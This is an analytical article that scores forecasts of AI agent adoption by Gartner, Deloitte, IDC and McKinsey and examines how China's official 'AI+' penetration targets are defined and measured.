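But both kinds of prediction create a need for advice. A company that expects to have 150,000 agents needs help controlling them, and a company that fears its projects will be cancelled needs help choosing them. Gartner ended the release on cancelled projects by directing clients to a report on how to avoid failure. Gartner's *Ask the Analyst*, an advertisement for a conference session, opens with the forecast of 150,000 agents and invites people to bring questions about preventing chaos. Gartner therefore has more commercial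 interest in predicting change and danger than in being optimistic. A prediction that a technology will spread slowly and cause few problems would sell little advice, and the table contains no such prediction.

The evidence behind the 40% cancellation figure is thin. Gartner published it with a poll of 3,412 people who attended a webinar in January 2025. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI and 42% said conservatively. The poll did not measure how many projects had failed, and people who attend a webinar run by a technology adviser are unusually interested in technology. Official British data from about the same time showed that around 1% of businesses used agents.

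Gartner has made similar predictions about other technologies. In 2001 it expected more than half of the world's online government projects to fail by the end of 2004. The following year, according to Nextgov's *Study* (2002), it found that over 60% failed or fell short of their objectives, which is a looser test than failure alone. Holincheck expected half of spending on online services for employees to have no significant effect on business results. Gartner (2014) said that half of "digital transformation" projects would be unmanageable by the end of 2016. Because the prediction that 40% of agent projects will be canceled is close to Gartner's usual estimate for large computing projects, it may be right but may also reveal little about agents in particular.

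One argument for Gartner's forecast of cancellations has weakened. In June 2025, Verma said that current models lacked the maturity to pursue complex business goals or follow detailed instructions over time. Agents have since become able to complete some week-long software tasks, although they still fail often. But Gartner expected rising costs, unclear value and poor control of risks to cause the cancellations, and better models do not remove these problems. They may even raise costs, since agents that take on longer tasks use more computing power. According to Infocom, Gartner now expects that by 2027, companies that pay for IT operations agents by usage, without a cap, will exceed their original cost estimates by more than 50%.

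Some buyers already discount Gartner's predictions. Greg Morley, head of technology at the British company United Living, told Tech Monitor that analysts' predictions tend to be aspirational and suit companies with large budgets, though they occasionally strengthen a business case. Shaun Le Geyt of the charity Parkinson's UK called Gartner a "massive selling machine". Gartner replied to such doubts by saying that its peer review is rigorous. According to a review published by LSE, Pollock and Williams think critics have dismissed Gartner's work without trying to understand how analysts produce it.

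### How the older predictions turned out

In October 2015, Gartner (2015) predicted that by 2020, software agents "outside of human control" would take part in 5% of all economic transactions. Gartner did not count existing trading programs, because people still controlled the systems around them. The new agents would have their own money and operate on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single organisation controls.

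Gartner's prediction for 2020 was bold, and its failure is clear, because it counted only agents beyond human control. Gartner's own later figures put the share of day-to-day work decisions made by agentic AI at 0% in 2024, so agents beyond human control were not taking part in 5% of transactions in 2020.

The same list included a prediction that more than 3 million workers would have a "robo-boss" by 2018. This prediction is easier to defend. Gartner described software that monitors workers through their output and customers' ratings and makes decisions that once needed a human manager. By 2018, ride-hailing apps were allocating work to millions of drivers and could suspend those with low ratings. But Gartner did not say whether it meant to include such drivers or only people in ordinary jobs, so the prediction could be judged right or wrong.

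Gartner also expected "smart agents" to handle 40% of interactions with mobile devices by 2020, as people moved away from apps. People in 2020 still used apps for nearly everything. In August 2025, Gartner predicted that a third of "user experiences" would move from applications to agents by 2028. The newer prediction is similar, but it concerns business software and has a smaller share and a later date.

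The table gives a verdict on these and other predictions whose dates have passed or will pass this month.

| Published | Prediction | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | More than half of the 2,000 largest companies will have moved their ten most critical processes online | 2006 to 2008 | Outsiders could not count it |
| 2015 | Agents outside human control take part in 5% of transactions | 2020 | Wrong |
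| 2015 | More than 3 million workers have a "robo-boss" | 2018 | Right if ride-hailing apps count |
| 2015 | Smart agents handle 40% of mobile interactions | 2020 | Wrong |
| 2015 | Machines write 20% of business content | 2018 | Probably wrong |
| 2015 | 45% of the fastest-growing companies have more "smart machines" than employees | 2018 | Too vague to score |
| 2017 | Brands that adapt early to voice and visual search raise online revenue by 30% | 2021 | Too vague to score |
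| 2022 | Software at least partly automates 95% of decisions that use data | 2025 | Too vague to score |
| 2022 | A quarter of people spend an hour a day in the metaverse | 2026 | Wrong |
| 2022 | Transformers underlie half of the uses of AI for language | 2026 | Right, and probably too low |

The prediction about voice and visual search, from Gartner (2017), has a common difficulty, in that it makes a claim about cause and effect. Online sales rose sharply during the pandemic, so brands that redesigned their websites may well have gained 30% by 2021, but so did many that had not. Only a comparison with similar brands could test whether the redesign caused the gain. The earliest prediction in the table, from Gartner (2001), has an unusually precise definition, but applying it would require access to the internal processes of 2,000 companies.

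The last three predictions come from Duncan. In 2022, Gartner overestimated the then-fashionable metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that would have needed about two billion daily visitors to match the prediction. If anything, it underestimated the transformer, the type of neural network that is behind today's language models and led to agents. Gartner expected transformers to grow from under 5% of language applications in 2021 to half by 2026, and they now dominate the field.

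These predictions are mostly about automation and are not a random sample, so the table does not give a success rate. Still, the predictions most like today's, about software that acts for people, did badly when they were specific enough to check. Gartner (2025) also predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026, a deadline that falls this month. Scoring that prediction will require deciding which courts to include and how directly AI must have caused the death.

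### The Hype Cycle

Gartner's best-known forecasting tool is the Hype Cycle, a curve that is supposed to describe how expectations of a new technology climb to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as people learn what the technology is good for. The curve is one way to reconcile Gartner's predictions that many agent projects will be cancelled by 2027 and that agents will be widespread in 2028. The predictions are also compatible without it, because a company can cancel four projects out of ten and still expand the other six.

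The Hype Cycle curve is widely used despite limited evidence for it. Pollock and Williams cite Arie Rip, a scholar of technology, who in 2006 called it a "folk theory", meaning that people recognise it and draw conclusions from it but researchers had not tested it systematically. They also cite critics who object that it is too general and allows for too little variation between technologies. Pollock and Williams consider these criticisms fair, but they are more interested in how Gartner makes such a simple picture persuasive.

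The curve is also weak as a forecasting tool because it fits almost any history if the forecaster can choose the dates afterwards. If companies lost interest in agents in 2027, that would count as the trough; a return of interest in 2029 would count as recovery, and continued disinterest would count as a longer trough. To make a testable prediction from the curve, a forecaster would have to say in advance how far interest will fall, by what measure, and when it will recover.

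### Gartner's influence on governments

Gartner has governments among its customers and has used its predictions to support advice on public policy. In 2001, it urged the United States to appoint a chief information officer for the whole federal government. Government Executive's *Consulting group joins call for federal CIO* (2001) lists the predictions on which Gartner based its recommendations. One was that simpler services would eliminate a third of federal programmes by 2008, which did not happen. Another was that new parties or political coalitions would win at least 30% of the vote in presidential elections between 2008 and 2020. The Democrats and Republicans together won well over 90% of the vote in all four elections. The appointment may still have been a good idea, but these predictions were poor reasons for it.

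Pollock and Williams observed Gartner's influence more closely at an English council they call Melchester. The council was choosing a system to manage its dealings with residents and paid Gartner for background on its favourite supplier. Gartner's analysts in Britain had never heard of the company, and neither had two specialists in the United States who between them took 400 to 500 calls from clients a year. Gartner wrote that the supplier's proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests.

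The supplier replied that its product did not fit any of Gartner's categories. Another Gartner analyst then met the company, was impressed, and advised the council not to give much weight to the fact that her colleagues did not know it. But some members of the buying team had already turned against the supplier, and the council soon dropped it. Gartner's first opinion was based on little more than the fact that clients had not mentioned the supplier in phone calls.

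## Adoption and market projections by Deloitte, IDC and McKinsey

Gartner rarely explains how it produces its numbers. Three other well-known projections are easier to assess because each has a recognisable method. Deloitte drew on a survey of companies' plans, IDC counted agents, and the McKinsey Global Institute calculated how many working hours machines could take over.

### Pilots or deployments?

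In late 2024 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte predicted that 25% of companies using generative AI would launch "agentic AI pilots or proofs of concept" in 2025, and 50% in 2027. A proof of concept is a small trial to find out whether something works. Deloitte excluded chatbots and "co-pilots", which only respond to a person's prompts, so its definition of an agent was stricter than the one many sellers used.

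In the press release, Deloitte (2024) gave the same two percentages for companies that would "deploy AI agents", which is a much stronger claim. According to the longer article, only 30% of generative AI pilots reach full production. If agents did no better and the 25% of companies with pilots ran one each, 7.5% of all companies using generative AI would have an agent in production. If they ran three each, with independent chances of success, the share would be about 16%, because 66% of the companies with pilots would get at least one into production (1 − 0.7³).

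TrendWatching's *Autonomous allies for all?* says Deloitte based the forecast on its own survey. Deloitte's *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* surveyed 2,773 business leaders between July and September 2024. FutureCIO reports that 26% of their organisations were already exploring agents to a large extent, and 42% to some extent. Deloitte may have rounded the 26% to 25% and assumed that companies already looking hard at agents would run a trial by the end of 2025. That assumption would be cautious for pilots, but it would be bold to assume that the same companies would deploy agents. "Exploring" can also mean as little as sending two people to a conference.

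### How many companies use agents

Published estimates of how many companies used agents in 2025 run from about 1% to 75%. The lowest comes from a British government survey early that year. Most of the others come from Deloitte. Its 2025 survey on emerging technology found that 30% of organisations were exploring agents, 38% were piloting them, 14% had something ready to deploy and 11% were using agents in production. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. A quarter said their organisations did not use agents at all, 52% said they used them minimally, 20% moderately and 3% more than that. *Agent Adoption* (2025), from the market research firm IDC, put the share of enterprises with agents in production at 40% in the United States and 27% in China.

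| Survey | Organisations covered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government, early 2025 | All businesses surveyed | Any use of agentic AI | about 1% |
| British government, early 2025 | Businesses using AI | Any use of agentic AI | 7% |
| Deloitte, emerging technology, 2025 | Surveyed organisations | In production | 11% |
| Deloitte, State of AI, 2025 | Companies with AI initiatives | At least moderate use | 23% |
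| IDC, 2025 | US enterprises | In production | 40% |
| Deloitte, emerging technology, 2025 | Surveyed organisations | Piloting or further along | 63% |
| Deloitte, State of AI, 2025 | Companies with AI initiatives | At least minimal use | 75% |

(The 63% assumes that each organisation chose only one of Deloitte's four answers. The answers add up to 93%, which fits.)

Much of the variation comes from sampling. All 3,235 leaders in the *State of AI* survey were directors or executives directly involved in their companies' AI work, so companies with no AI projects could not appear in the results. Deloitte's findings about "companies" therefore describe only those that already have an AI programme, which are a minority in official statistics.

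The threshold for "use" matters just as much. Among the same leaders, the share using agents is 75% if minimal use counts, 23% if use must be at least moderate, and 3% if it must be at least extensive. Deloitte wrote in its summary that 74% of companies "plan to deploy agentic AI within two years". But it had asked how extensively they expected to use agents, and 74% expected at least moderate use. Counting minimal use, 75% already had agents and 95% expected to have them.

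Respondents' positions may also affect their answers. Allen suggests that senior leaders now face pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, which could inflate reported use in surveys of executives. On the other hand, about one in ten respondents to the Census Bureau's business survey did not know whether their firm used AI. Surveys disagreed about AI use even before agents. Allen cites a review of 16 American surveys from around mid-2024, in which estimates of AI use at work ranged from about 5% to 40%.

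### What the official surveys show

Official figures for overall AI use set an upper limit on agent adoption, because a firm that uses an agent is using AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives 19.8% for early May, ranging from about 14% in retail to 39.7% in the information sector. Use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

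IDC's 40% share for agents in production is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The U.S. Census Bureau found that 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI for any purpose. IDC may have surveyed only very large companies. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services use AI. But a result for such firms would be weak evidence about American business in general.

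The working paper also shows that much of the use is shallow. Of the firms using AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT, and 66% use it only to help people with tasks. AI had led to job cuts at 2% of firms. Workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it, so a survey of managers can miss some use.

Usage data from companies that sell agents avoid some of these problems because they record what people do. But Anthropic's figures on how long its programming agent works without interruption, for example, cover only its own users, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of firms have an agent.

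### Scoring Deloitte's forecast for 2025

Agent pilots spread faster than Deloitte forecast, at least among the organisations it surveys. If 63% were piloting agents or had gone further, the share was far above the forecast of 25% and had passed the 50% forecast for 2027 two years early. Some of those pilots may have started in 2024, and Deloitte does not describe the sample for its emerging-technology survey, but neither problem is likely to explain such a large gap.

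The press release's version of the forecast, which predicted deployment, probably failed, because only 11% of organisations were using agents in production. Another 14% had a system ready to deploy, which would bring the total to exactly 25%, but they had not yet deployed it. The best evidence in Deloitte's favour is the 23% with at least moderate use, though that figure comes from companies with active AI programmes and a question that did not mention production. Deloitte's own figure for how often pilots succeed implies a deployment rate between 7.5% and 16%, a range that includes the actual 11%. Deloitte could therefore have forecast deployment well from evidence it already had.

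The British survey supports the same conclusion, since only 7% of businesses using AI had agents. It took place early in 2025, so it cannot show what had happened by December.

Both versions of the forecast covered only companies that use generative AI. Around the end of 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, so at most 18% used generative AI. A quarter of that is at most 4.5% of all firms, so "one company in four" in a presentation could mean fewer than one in twenty.

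IDC was bolder, predicting in a list of AI forecasts that half of organisations would use agents configured for specific business functions by 2025. It later put the share at 40% for American enterprises and 27% for Chinese ones, which suggests that the forecast was too high in both countries. Including smaller organisations would lower the shares further.

Deloitte (2025) made another prediction whose deadline falls this month, that "as many as 75% of companies may invest in agentic AI" by the end of 2026. Because of the wording "as many as" and "may", the prediction is consistent with almost any result.

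### A billion agents

In a November presentation, Microsoft (2025) cited an IDC projection of 1.3 billion AI agents by 2028. According to a footnote on the slide, the figure comes from a May 2025 IDC publication "sponsored by Microsoft".

A month later, IDC published the first results of a new model, projecting more than 1 billion actively deployed agents by 2029. That is 40 times as many as in 2025, which implies about 25 million in 2025. At a steady growth rate of about 2.5 times a year, there would be roughly 400 million agents in 2028, less than a third of the number on Microsoft's slide. The definitions may differ, since IDC's newer figure covers agents active on a given day and the older one may include idle agents, but IDC does not compare the two.

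Whatever model a forecaster uses, a count of business agents amounts to a product:

agents = number of firms × share of firms using agents × agents per firm

The central row below uses invented inputs that happen to give 1.3 billion. The other rows divide or multiply each input by 1.3.

| | Firms | Share using agents | Agents per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15.4 million | 38.5% | 100 | 0.59 billion |
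| Central | 20 million | 50% | 130 | 1.3 billion |
| High | 26 million | 65% | 169 | 2.86 billion |

A forecaster who puts the share of firms adopting agents at 50% when it turns out to be 38.5% is 1.3 times too high, an error few people would object to. If a forecast multiplies three estimates and all are too high by that factor, the total is 2.2 times too high, and nearly five times what it would be if all three were too low by the same factor. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 1.6 times. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone who expects firms to adopt agents quickly will probably also expect each firm to have many.

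The number of agents per firm is also far less certain than assumed in the table. A company that runs 50 copies of one invoice-checking program could report one agent or 50. Differences in counting may partly explain why Gartner's forecast of 10 billion agents by the end of 2030 is ten times IDC's figure for 2029.

Estimating the size of a market requires a fourth input, the yearly spending per agent. Deloitte cites estimates that the market for agentic AI will grow from $8.5 billion in 2026 to $35 billion in 2030, or about 42% a year. Deloitte itself predicts that the 2030 market could be up to 30% larger, or $45 billion, if companies coordinate their agents better. Its summary leads with the $45 billion figure but includes the condition.

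IDC's forecast does not fit with a market of $35 billion in 2030. IDC expects the cost of supplying agents with tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, to exceed $68 billion a year by 2029, more than that whole market would be worth a year later. The $35 billion may cover only some kinds of software, so two companies that present "the agent market" to their boards could be discussing quite different things.

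IDC's model also uses an ambiguous unit, "tokens/calls". It projects 217 billion agent actions a day and 3.7 trillion tokens/calls, or about 17 per action. Seventeen tokens are roughly a dozen words, too few for an agent to read an invoice. Seventeen calls to other software would be more plausible, but a call can use thousands of tokens. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much computing IDC expects agents to need, which a company building data centres would want to know.

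### From tasks to trillions

In *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) at the McKinsey Global Institute, McKinsey's research arm, estimate that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American working hours, 44% through agents and 13% through robots. They say this measures technical potential and is not a forecast of job losses.

Their "agents" include every machine that does non-physical work, with or without AI. An old program that copies figures from one spreadsheet to another would qualify. The 44% therefore covers much more than AI agents in the usual sense.

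The researchers use government databases to divide about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities. For each activity, they judge which human abilities it requires and at what level, then compare these with what machines can do, including machines that have worked only in a laboratory. Adding up the hours spent on activities that machines could perform gives the 57%. Their other, more optimistic estimate is 65%.

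The researchers convert hours into money by multiplying them by wages. For example, a payroll clerk might earn $50,000 a year for a 40-hour week and spend 24 of those hours entering and checking data. If machines could do all of that work but none of the rest, the technical potential would be 60% of the job, or $30,000 in annual wages.

Yee and colleagues then assume that employers will automate at a pace midway between an early and a late scenario. At that pace, employers would automate 27% of current working hours by 2030, just under half of the technical potential. If the clerk's job followed the same ratio, its contribution would fall from $30,000 to about $14,000.

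Nationally, automating 27% of hours corresponds to $2.9 trillion a year, or about $107 billion per percentage point. Without the adoption curve, the total would be $6.4 trillion. If employers automated only 10% of hours by 2030, the value would be about $1.1 trillion, even if the estimate of what machines can do were perfect.

The 27% looks high given the report's own evidence. At the midpoint, employers would be using nearly half of the potential by 2030, but Yee and colleagues say adoption "may take decades". They point out that electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and that only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud in 2023, although the technology had been widely available since the mid-2000s.

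Of the $2.9 trillion, $1.5 trillion comes from capabilities that existed before the recent advances in generative AI. This counts against fast adoption, even if it could also be seen as a head start for employers. If companies could have automated that work years ago and still employ people to do it, the obstacle was probably not the technology, and better agents may not remove it.

The $2.9 trillion is also a gross figure. It leaves out the cost of buying and running the machines and the value of whatever people do with the time they save. It is not a forecast of profit or economic growth, and a board that compares it with the price of an AI system will overestimate the return.

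The European edition of McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* also presents its estimates as potential. It estimates that existing technology could automate 58% of working hours in ten countries and that this could be worth up to $1.9 trillion by 2030, but says that gradual adoption would bring significantly less.

Nobody yet measures the share of work hours that machines have taken over, but the nearest evidence suggests it is still small. Allen reports that in November 2025, 12% of American workers used generative AI for work every day, and 35% of surveyed executives used AI for no more than an hour a week.

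### Are the projections biased?

Adoption forecasts are often based on companies' own expectations, so a bias in those expectations will carry over to the forecasts. Recent official US data show a mild upward bias. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and 22% expected to within six months. By early May the share had risen to 19.8%. That was about half of the expected increase, though some firms still had weeks left in their six-month window. In earlier rounds of the survey, firms sometimes underestimated their future use.

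Executives in Deloitte's surveys seem more optimistic. In the *State of AI* survey, 25% said their organisation had put at least 40% of its AI experiments into production, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. Yet most respondents thought it would take more than a year to resolve the main problems with their priority AI projects. Allen cites research in which senior leaders expected larger productivity gains from AI than workers did. A forecast based on leaders' answers will probably overestimate deployment, even if nobody adjusts it for commercial reasons.

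The influence of commercial interest is harder to detect. The Microsoft-sponsored count was about three times the figure implied by IDC's later model, as one would expect if sponsorship had inflated it. But this is a single comparison, and the two figures may rest on different definitions. IDC also has reason to be careful because its clients include companies that supply computing power. A cloud provider that built capacity for 1.3 billion agents would bear the cost of the excess if there were only 400 million.

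A company that started a pilot because "25% of enterprises" were doing so would be much less likely to notice that the figure was wrong. If the pilot fails, its managers will blame the software or their own data before they question a percentage in a press release.

McKinsey's institute says that the firm's partners fund all of its research and that nobody commissions it. Those partners also sell advice on reorganising companies, and the report concludes that most of the value depends on redesigning how people work. This commercial interest may have influenced which obstacles the researchers emphasised, but it does not make the 57% wrong, and their choice of the lower of two estimates for the headline counts in their favour.

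Deloitte publishes many unflattering results, including the 11% in production. For *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), Deloitte surveyed 501 American leaders, all from organisations that were at least piloting agents. Even in this favourable sample, only 15% had scaled up systems of several agents working across departments, and 5% called their business processes highly prepared. These results do little to promote agents, but Deloitte, like Gartner, sells help to clients who feel unready.

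In its 2025 edition, Deloitte revisited seven topics from its earlier predictions and wrote, "We did really well!" Like Forrester and Nucleus Research, Deloitte was assessing its own predictions.

Advisers also repeat each other's forecasts. Deloitte's article on agent strategy cites Gartner's predictions for 2028 as evidence of momentum. It also repeats Gartner's 40% forecast for cancelled projects, but changes the main cause to old computer systems that cannot support agents. A reader who saw the figure in both places might think the two firms reached it independently.

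## China's official targets for the spread of AI agents

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, set targets in its August 2025 "AI+" plan for the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to reach 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government can help meet its own target by funding agents, buying them and ordering officials to promote them, whereas Gartner can't do this for its prediction that governments will adopt agents.

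### What the 70% refers to

The plan has a single rate for smart terminals and agents, although smart terminals are devices and agents are software. Its examples of smart terminals are connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. In the original Chinese text, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), the character 等 ("and so on") follows "agents", so the rate also covers other applications that the sentence does not name.

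Chinese state media disagreed about what the 70% meant. Lin's *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (2025) described it as the adoption of AI applications in six priority areas. CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025) mentioned only smart terminals. China Electronics News (2025) described the figure as "optimistically estimated", presenting it as a forecast rather than a target.

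Even for one kind of device, "penetration" could mean a share of sales, devices in use or people. Suppose that people keep a phone for four years, and that AI models make up none of the phones sold in the first year, 30% in the second and 60% in the third. At the end of the third year, AI models are 60% of that year's sales but only 22.5% of the phones in use.

Grouping devices with agents leaves even more room. Imagine a town where 40% of people have an AI phone, 30% a smart wearable, 25% a smart home device, and 10% use an agent. The average of the four rates is 26%. If owning one makes a person no more likely to own another, the share of people with at least one is:

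1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.9) = 0.72

An official could report either 26% or 72% for the same town, and the higher figure would still be 68.5% if nobody there used an agent. In practice, people who own one gadget tend to own several, which would lower these totals, but the plan's list also includes cars and robots, which would raise them.

There is a reasonable case for counting the two together, because new phones increasingly come with agents. Wei Ran, chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), lists support for agents among the features that distinguish an AI terminal from an older smart device, according to China Review News Agency's *人工智能終端 迎來“體檢表”* (2026). But a person can own such a phone without ever using its agent.

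The plan assigns coordination to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, but does not specify who will measure the rate. Two documents published on 8 May 2026 provide some of the definitions needed to measure it. The first is a set of guidelines on agents from three agencies, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports. The guidelines define an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on its own, and the agencies promised more monitoring, according to cnyes' *中國三部門聯合發表新規 推動智能體規範應用與創新發展*. The second is a national standard, published by ministries, that grades the intelligence of phones, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones. A statistician could build a penetration rate from these documents, but would first have to decide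 the minimum grade at which a device counts.

### How the government can raise the figure

The State Council's plan promises more public funding, uses government procurement and requires every region and department to carry it out. In March 2026 the government announced 800 billion yuan (about $116 billion) of new policy finance for major national projects, including AI, according to cnyes' *中國政府工作報告首提「智能經濟」* (2026).

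State-owned firms get their instructions through a separate plan for manufacturing, which eight government bodies issued in January 2026. CSET's translation lists the regulator of state-owned firms among them. The plan has a target for agents alone, which IDC gives as 1,000 "high-level" industrial agents by 2027. These agents could be counted once officials define "high-level".

The municipal government of Chongqing, which has more than 30 million people in south-west China, has turned the national target into a faster local one. Its *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), issued in December, set targets of more than 70% by 2026 and more than 80% by 2027. The *重庆市加快场景培育和开放推动新场景大规模应用行动方案* (2026), issued the following May to carry out another central instruction, commits the city to offering companies more than 2,000 opportunities to try out new technology. The city's five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*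 (2026), adds more vouchers to help companies rent computing power.

Private companies are also promoting AI use. People's Daily Online's *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and others have spent tens of billions of yuan on subsidies for AI services. In Hangzhou, customers queued for milk tea ordered through an AI assistant. Depending on the definition, someone who does this once for a discount might count as a user of agents even if they never do it again.

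Official backing does not guarantee that a target will be met. The United States Studies Centre notes that an earlier Chinese industrial plan greatly expanded manufacturing but had a more mixed record in aviation and integrated circuits. Targets for smart devices are easier to meet than targets for aircraft, because people replace their phones anyway and manufacturers are putting AI into the new ones.

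### Progress in 2026

Officials and state media have published several figures that bear on the target, though none of them is the rate in the plan.

| Measure | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People using generative AI | 42.8% | December 2025 |
| People using generative AI | above 50% | June 2026 |
| Larger manufacturers using AI | over 30% | end of 2025 |
| Larger manufacturers using AI in key tasks | over a third | October 2026 |
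| Industrial firms using AI and agents (IDC) | 47.5% | 2025 |
| AI models' share of phone and computer sales | over half (expected) | 2026 |
| Visits to Chinese-made agents | over 20 million a month | July 2026 |

*China's generative AI users top 600 mln* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that 602 million people in China used generative AI in December 2025. *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (Global Times, 2026) reports more than 700 million six months later. Users' share of China's population therefore rose by about seven percentage points in half a year, and at the same pace it would reach roughly 70% at the end of 2027. But most of this use does not involve agents. About three-quarters of users ask AI questions, and anyone who has used a generative AI product once in six months counts as a user.

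Use of agents appears to be far lower. *More than 30% of China’s large industrial enterprises have adopted AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes an NDRC official for the figure of 20 million monthly visits. Even if each visit came from a different person, the visitors would make up only about 1.4% of the population. The share may be higher, because the figure may leave out agents inside phones and shopping apps, but it would have to be 50 times as high to reach 70%.

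Whether China can reach 70% by 2027 for devices depends on whether the target means a share of sales or a share of people. The same official expected AI phones and computers to outsell other models for the first time in 2026. Companies shipped more than 100 million AI devices in 2025, and more than 100 million again in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). That is about one device for every seven people in China, assuming none were exported and nobody bought two. A 70% share of sales is well within reach, but getting devices to 70% of people would require a very large increase.

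The figures for industry are harder to reconcile. IDC found that the share of industrial firms using AI and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026). The NDRC quoted this at a briefing in August 2025, four months before the year ended. The industry ministry's figure for the end of 2025 was just over 30% of larger manufacturers. IDC may have surveyed a different group of firms, but a planning agency that wanted to report fast progress could choose the higher figure.

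Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) also changes what the ministry's 30% measures, describing it as a share of "major large and medium-sized enterprises" without mentioning manufacturing. Yicai's *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过1/3* (2026) reports that in October the National Bureau of Statistics put the share of larger manufacturers using AI in "key" tasks at over a third. If that figure is comparable to the ministry's 30%, adoption rose by only a few percentage points in ten months. At that pace, manufacturers would not reach 70% until the mid-2030s.

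### The industry-size goals of 2017

China has set dated targets for AI before. In its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017, the State Council gave three goals for the size of the industry:

| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

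China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, the industry minister said in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). By this official count, the industry reached three times its 2025 target and passed its 2030 target five years early. It very probably met its 2020 target of 150 billion yuan as well. If it had been worth less than that in 2020, it would have had to grow by more than 50% a year to reach 1.2 trillion in 2025, and it grew by only 40% in 2025, a boom year.

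Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) attributes the estimate to CAICT, a research institute under the ministry that promotes the industry. CCID's *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026) cites the ministry's previous figure of over 900 billion yuan "as of September 2025". If that was revenue for the first nine months, it is consistent with the later total, because the same pace would give about 1.2 trillion yuan over the full year. The industry would have grown by about a third in three months if the earlier figure was already a yearly one.

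It is also unclear whether "core" means what it meant in 2017. Chinese statisticians were still presenting a method for measuring the core industry at a conference in June 2026. *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026) proposes to count every company in some sectors and selected companies in others, and describes trial calculations for provinces. One of its four categories is intelligent terminals, so a phone maker's sales could count towards the core AI industry, depending on how much AI a phone needs to qualify.

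The boundary between core and related industries matters because the related industries are much larger. The Chongqing Development and Reform Commission's draft five-year plan, *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, valued Chongqing's core AI industry at 21.1 billion yuan, and core and related industries together at more than 200 billion. If China had exactly met both national goals for 2025, reclassifying 16% of the related industries as core would have tripled the core industry to 1.2 trillion yuan.

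There is no direct evidence that officials did this, and some of the growth is certainly real. Investors put about 250 billion yuan into Chinese AI companies in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as in all of 2025. A stricter definition could mean that China missed its 2025 goal, but only if it cut the official figure by two-thirds. The claim to have met the 2030 goal is much weaker, since a cut of just over a sixth would undo it.

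### Meeting a target by changing the count

A target can be met because people worked toward it or because officials changed what they count. Chongqing's government could raise its adoption rate by helping a thousand workshops install agents that schedule their machines. It could also raise the rate by the same amount, without changing anything in the workshops, by deciding that a scheduling program from 2015 that they already use counts as an agent.

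Chongqing changed its starting figures sharply between the draft and final versions of its plan. The draft listed 89 AI companies in 2025 and aimed for 200 by 2030. The final version, of July 2026, lists 392 companies for 2025, nearly double the draft's goal for 2030, and aims for 1,000. It does not explain the difference. But the starting figure for high-quality datasets fell from 340 to 85, and the one for large combined AI applications fell from 100 to 30. Lower starting figures make those goals harder to reach, so officials were evidently not just making the city look better.

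The draft also set a goal of 5,000 industry agents by 2030. The city had released a first batch of 30 industrial agents. The final plan drops the 5,000-agent goal, the only one that counted agents by themselves, and keeps the combined rate of 90% for terminals, agents and other applications. The column for that rate's 2025 level contains a dash. Seven months earlier, the same government had promised to pass 70% by 2026, a deadline that falls this month.

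Officials may not be under much pressure to fake the result. The plan classes the 90% target as "expected", a label Chinese planners use for goals that depend largely on the market, and reserves "binding" for two safety indicators. Missing an expected goal has milder consequences for an official than missing a binding one. But the city has promised to be ahead of the country, which gives it a reason to announce that it is, and it has not finished the monitoring system that would show whether this is true.

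Once officials publish a rate, readers can compare it with figures that weren't designed to measure the target, such as the regular survey of generative AI users. If the official rate passes 70% while the survey figure and the number of visits to agents barely change, the high rate is probably mostly a result of how officials defined it. If all three rise together, more people are using AI, though not necessarily because of the plan. China Innovation Watch reports that 54.6% of working-age Americans used generative AI in late 2025, compared with 42.8% of all Chinese people. This comparison overstates the US lead because the Chinese figure includes children and pensioners, but Americans reached that level without a national target.

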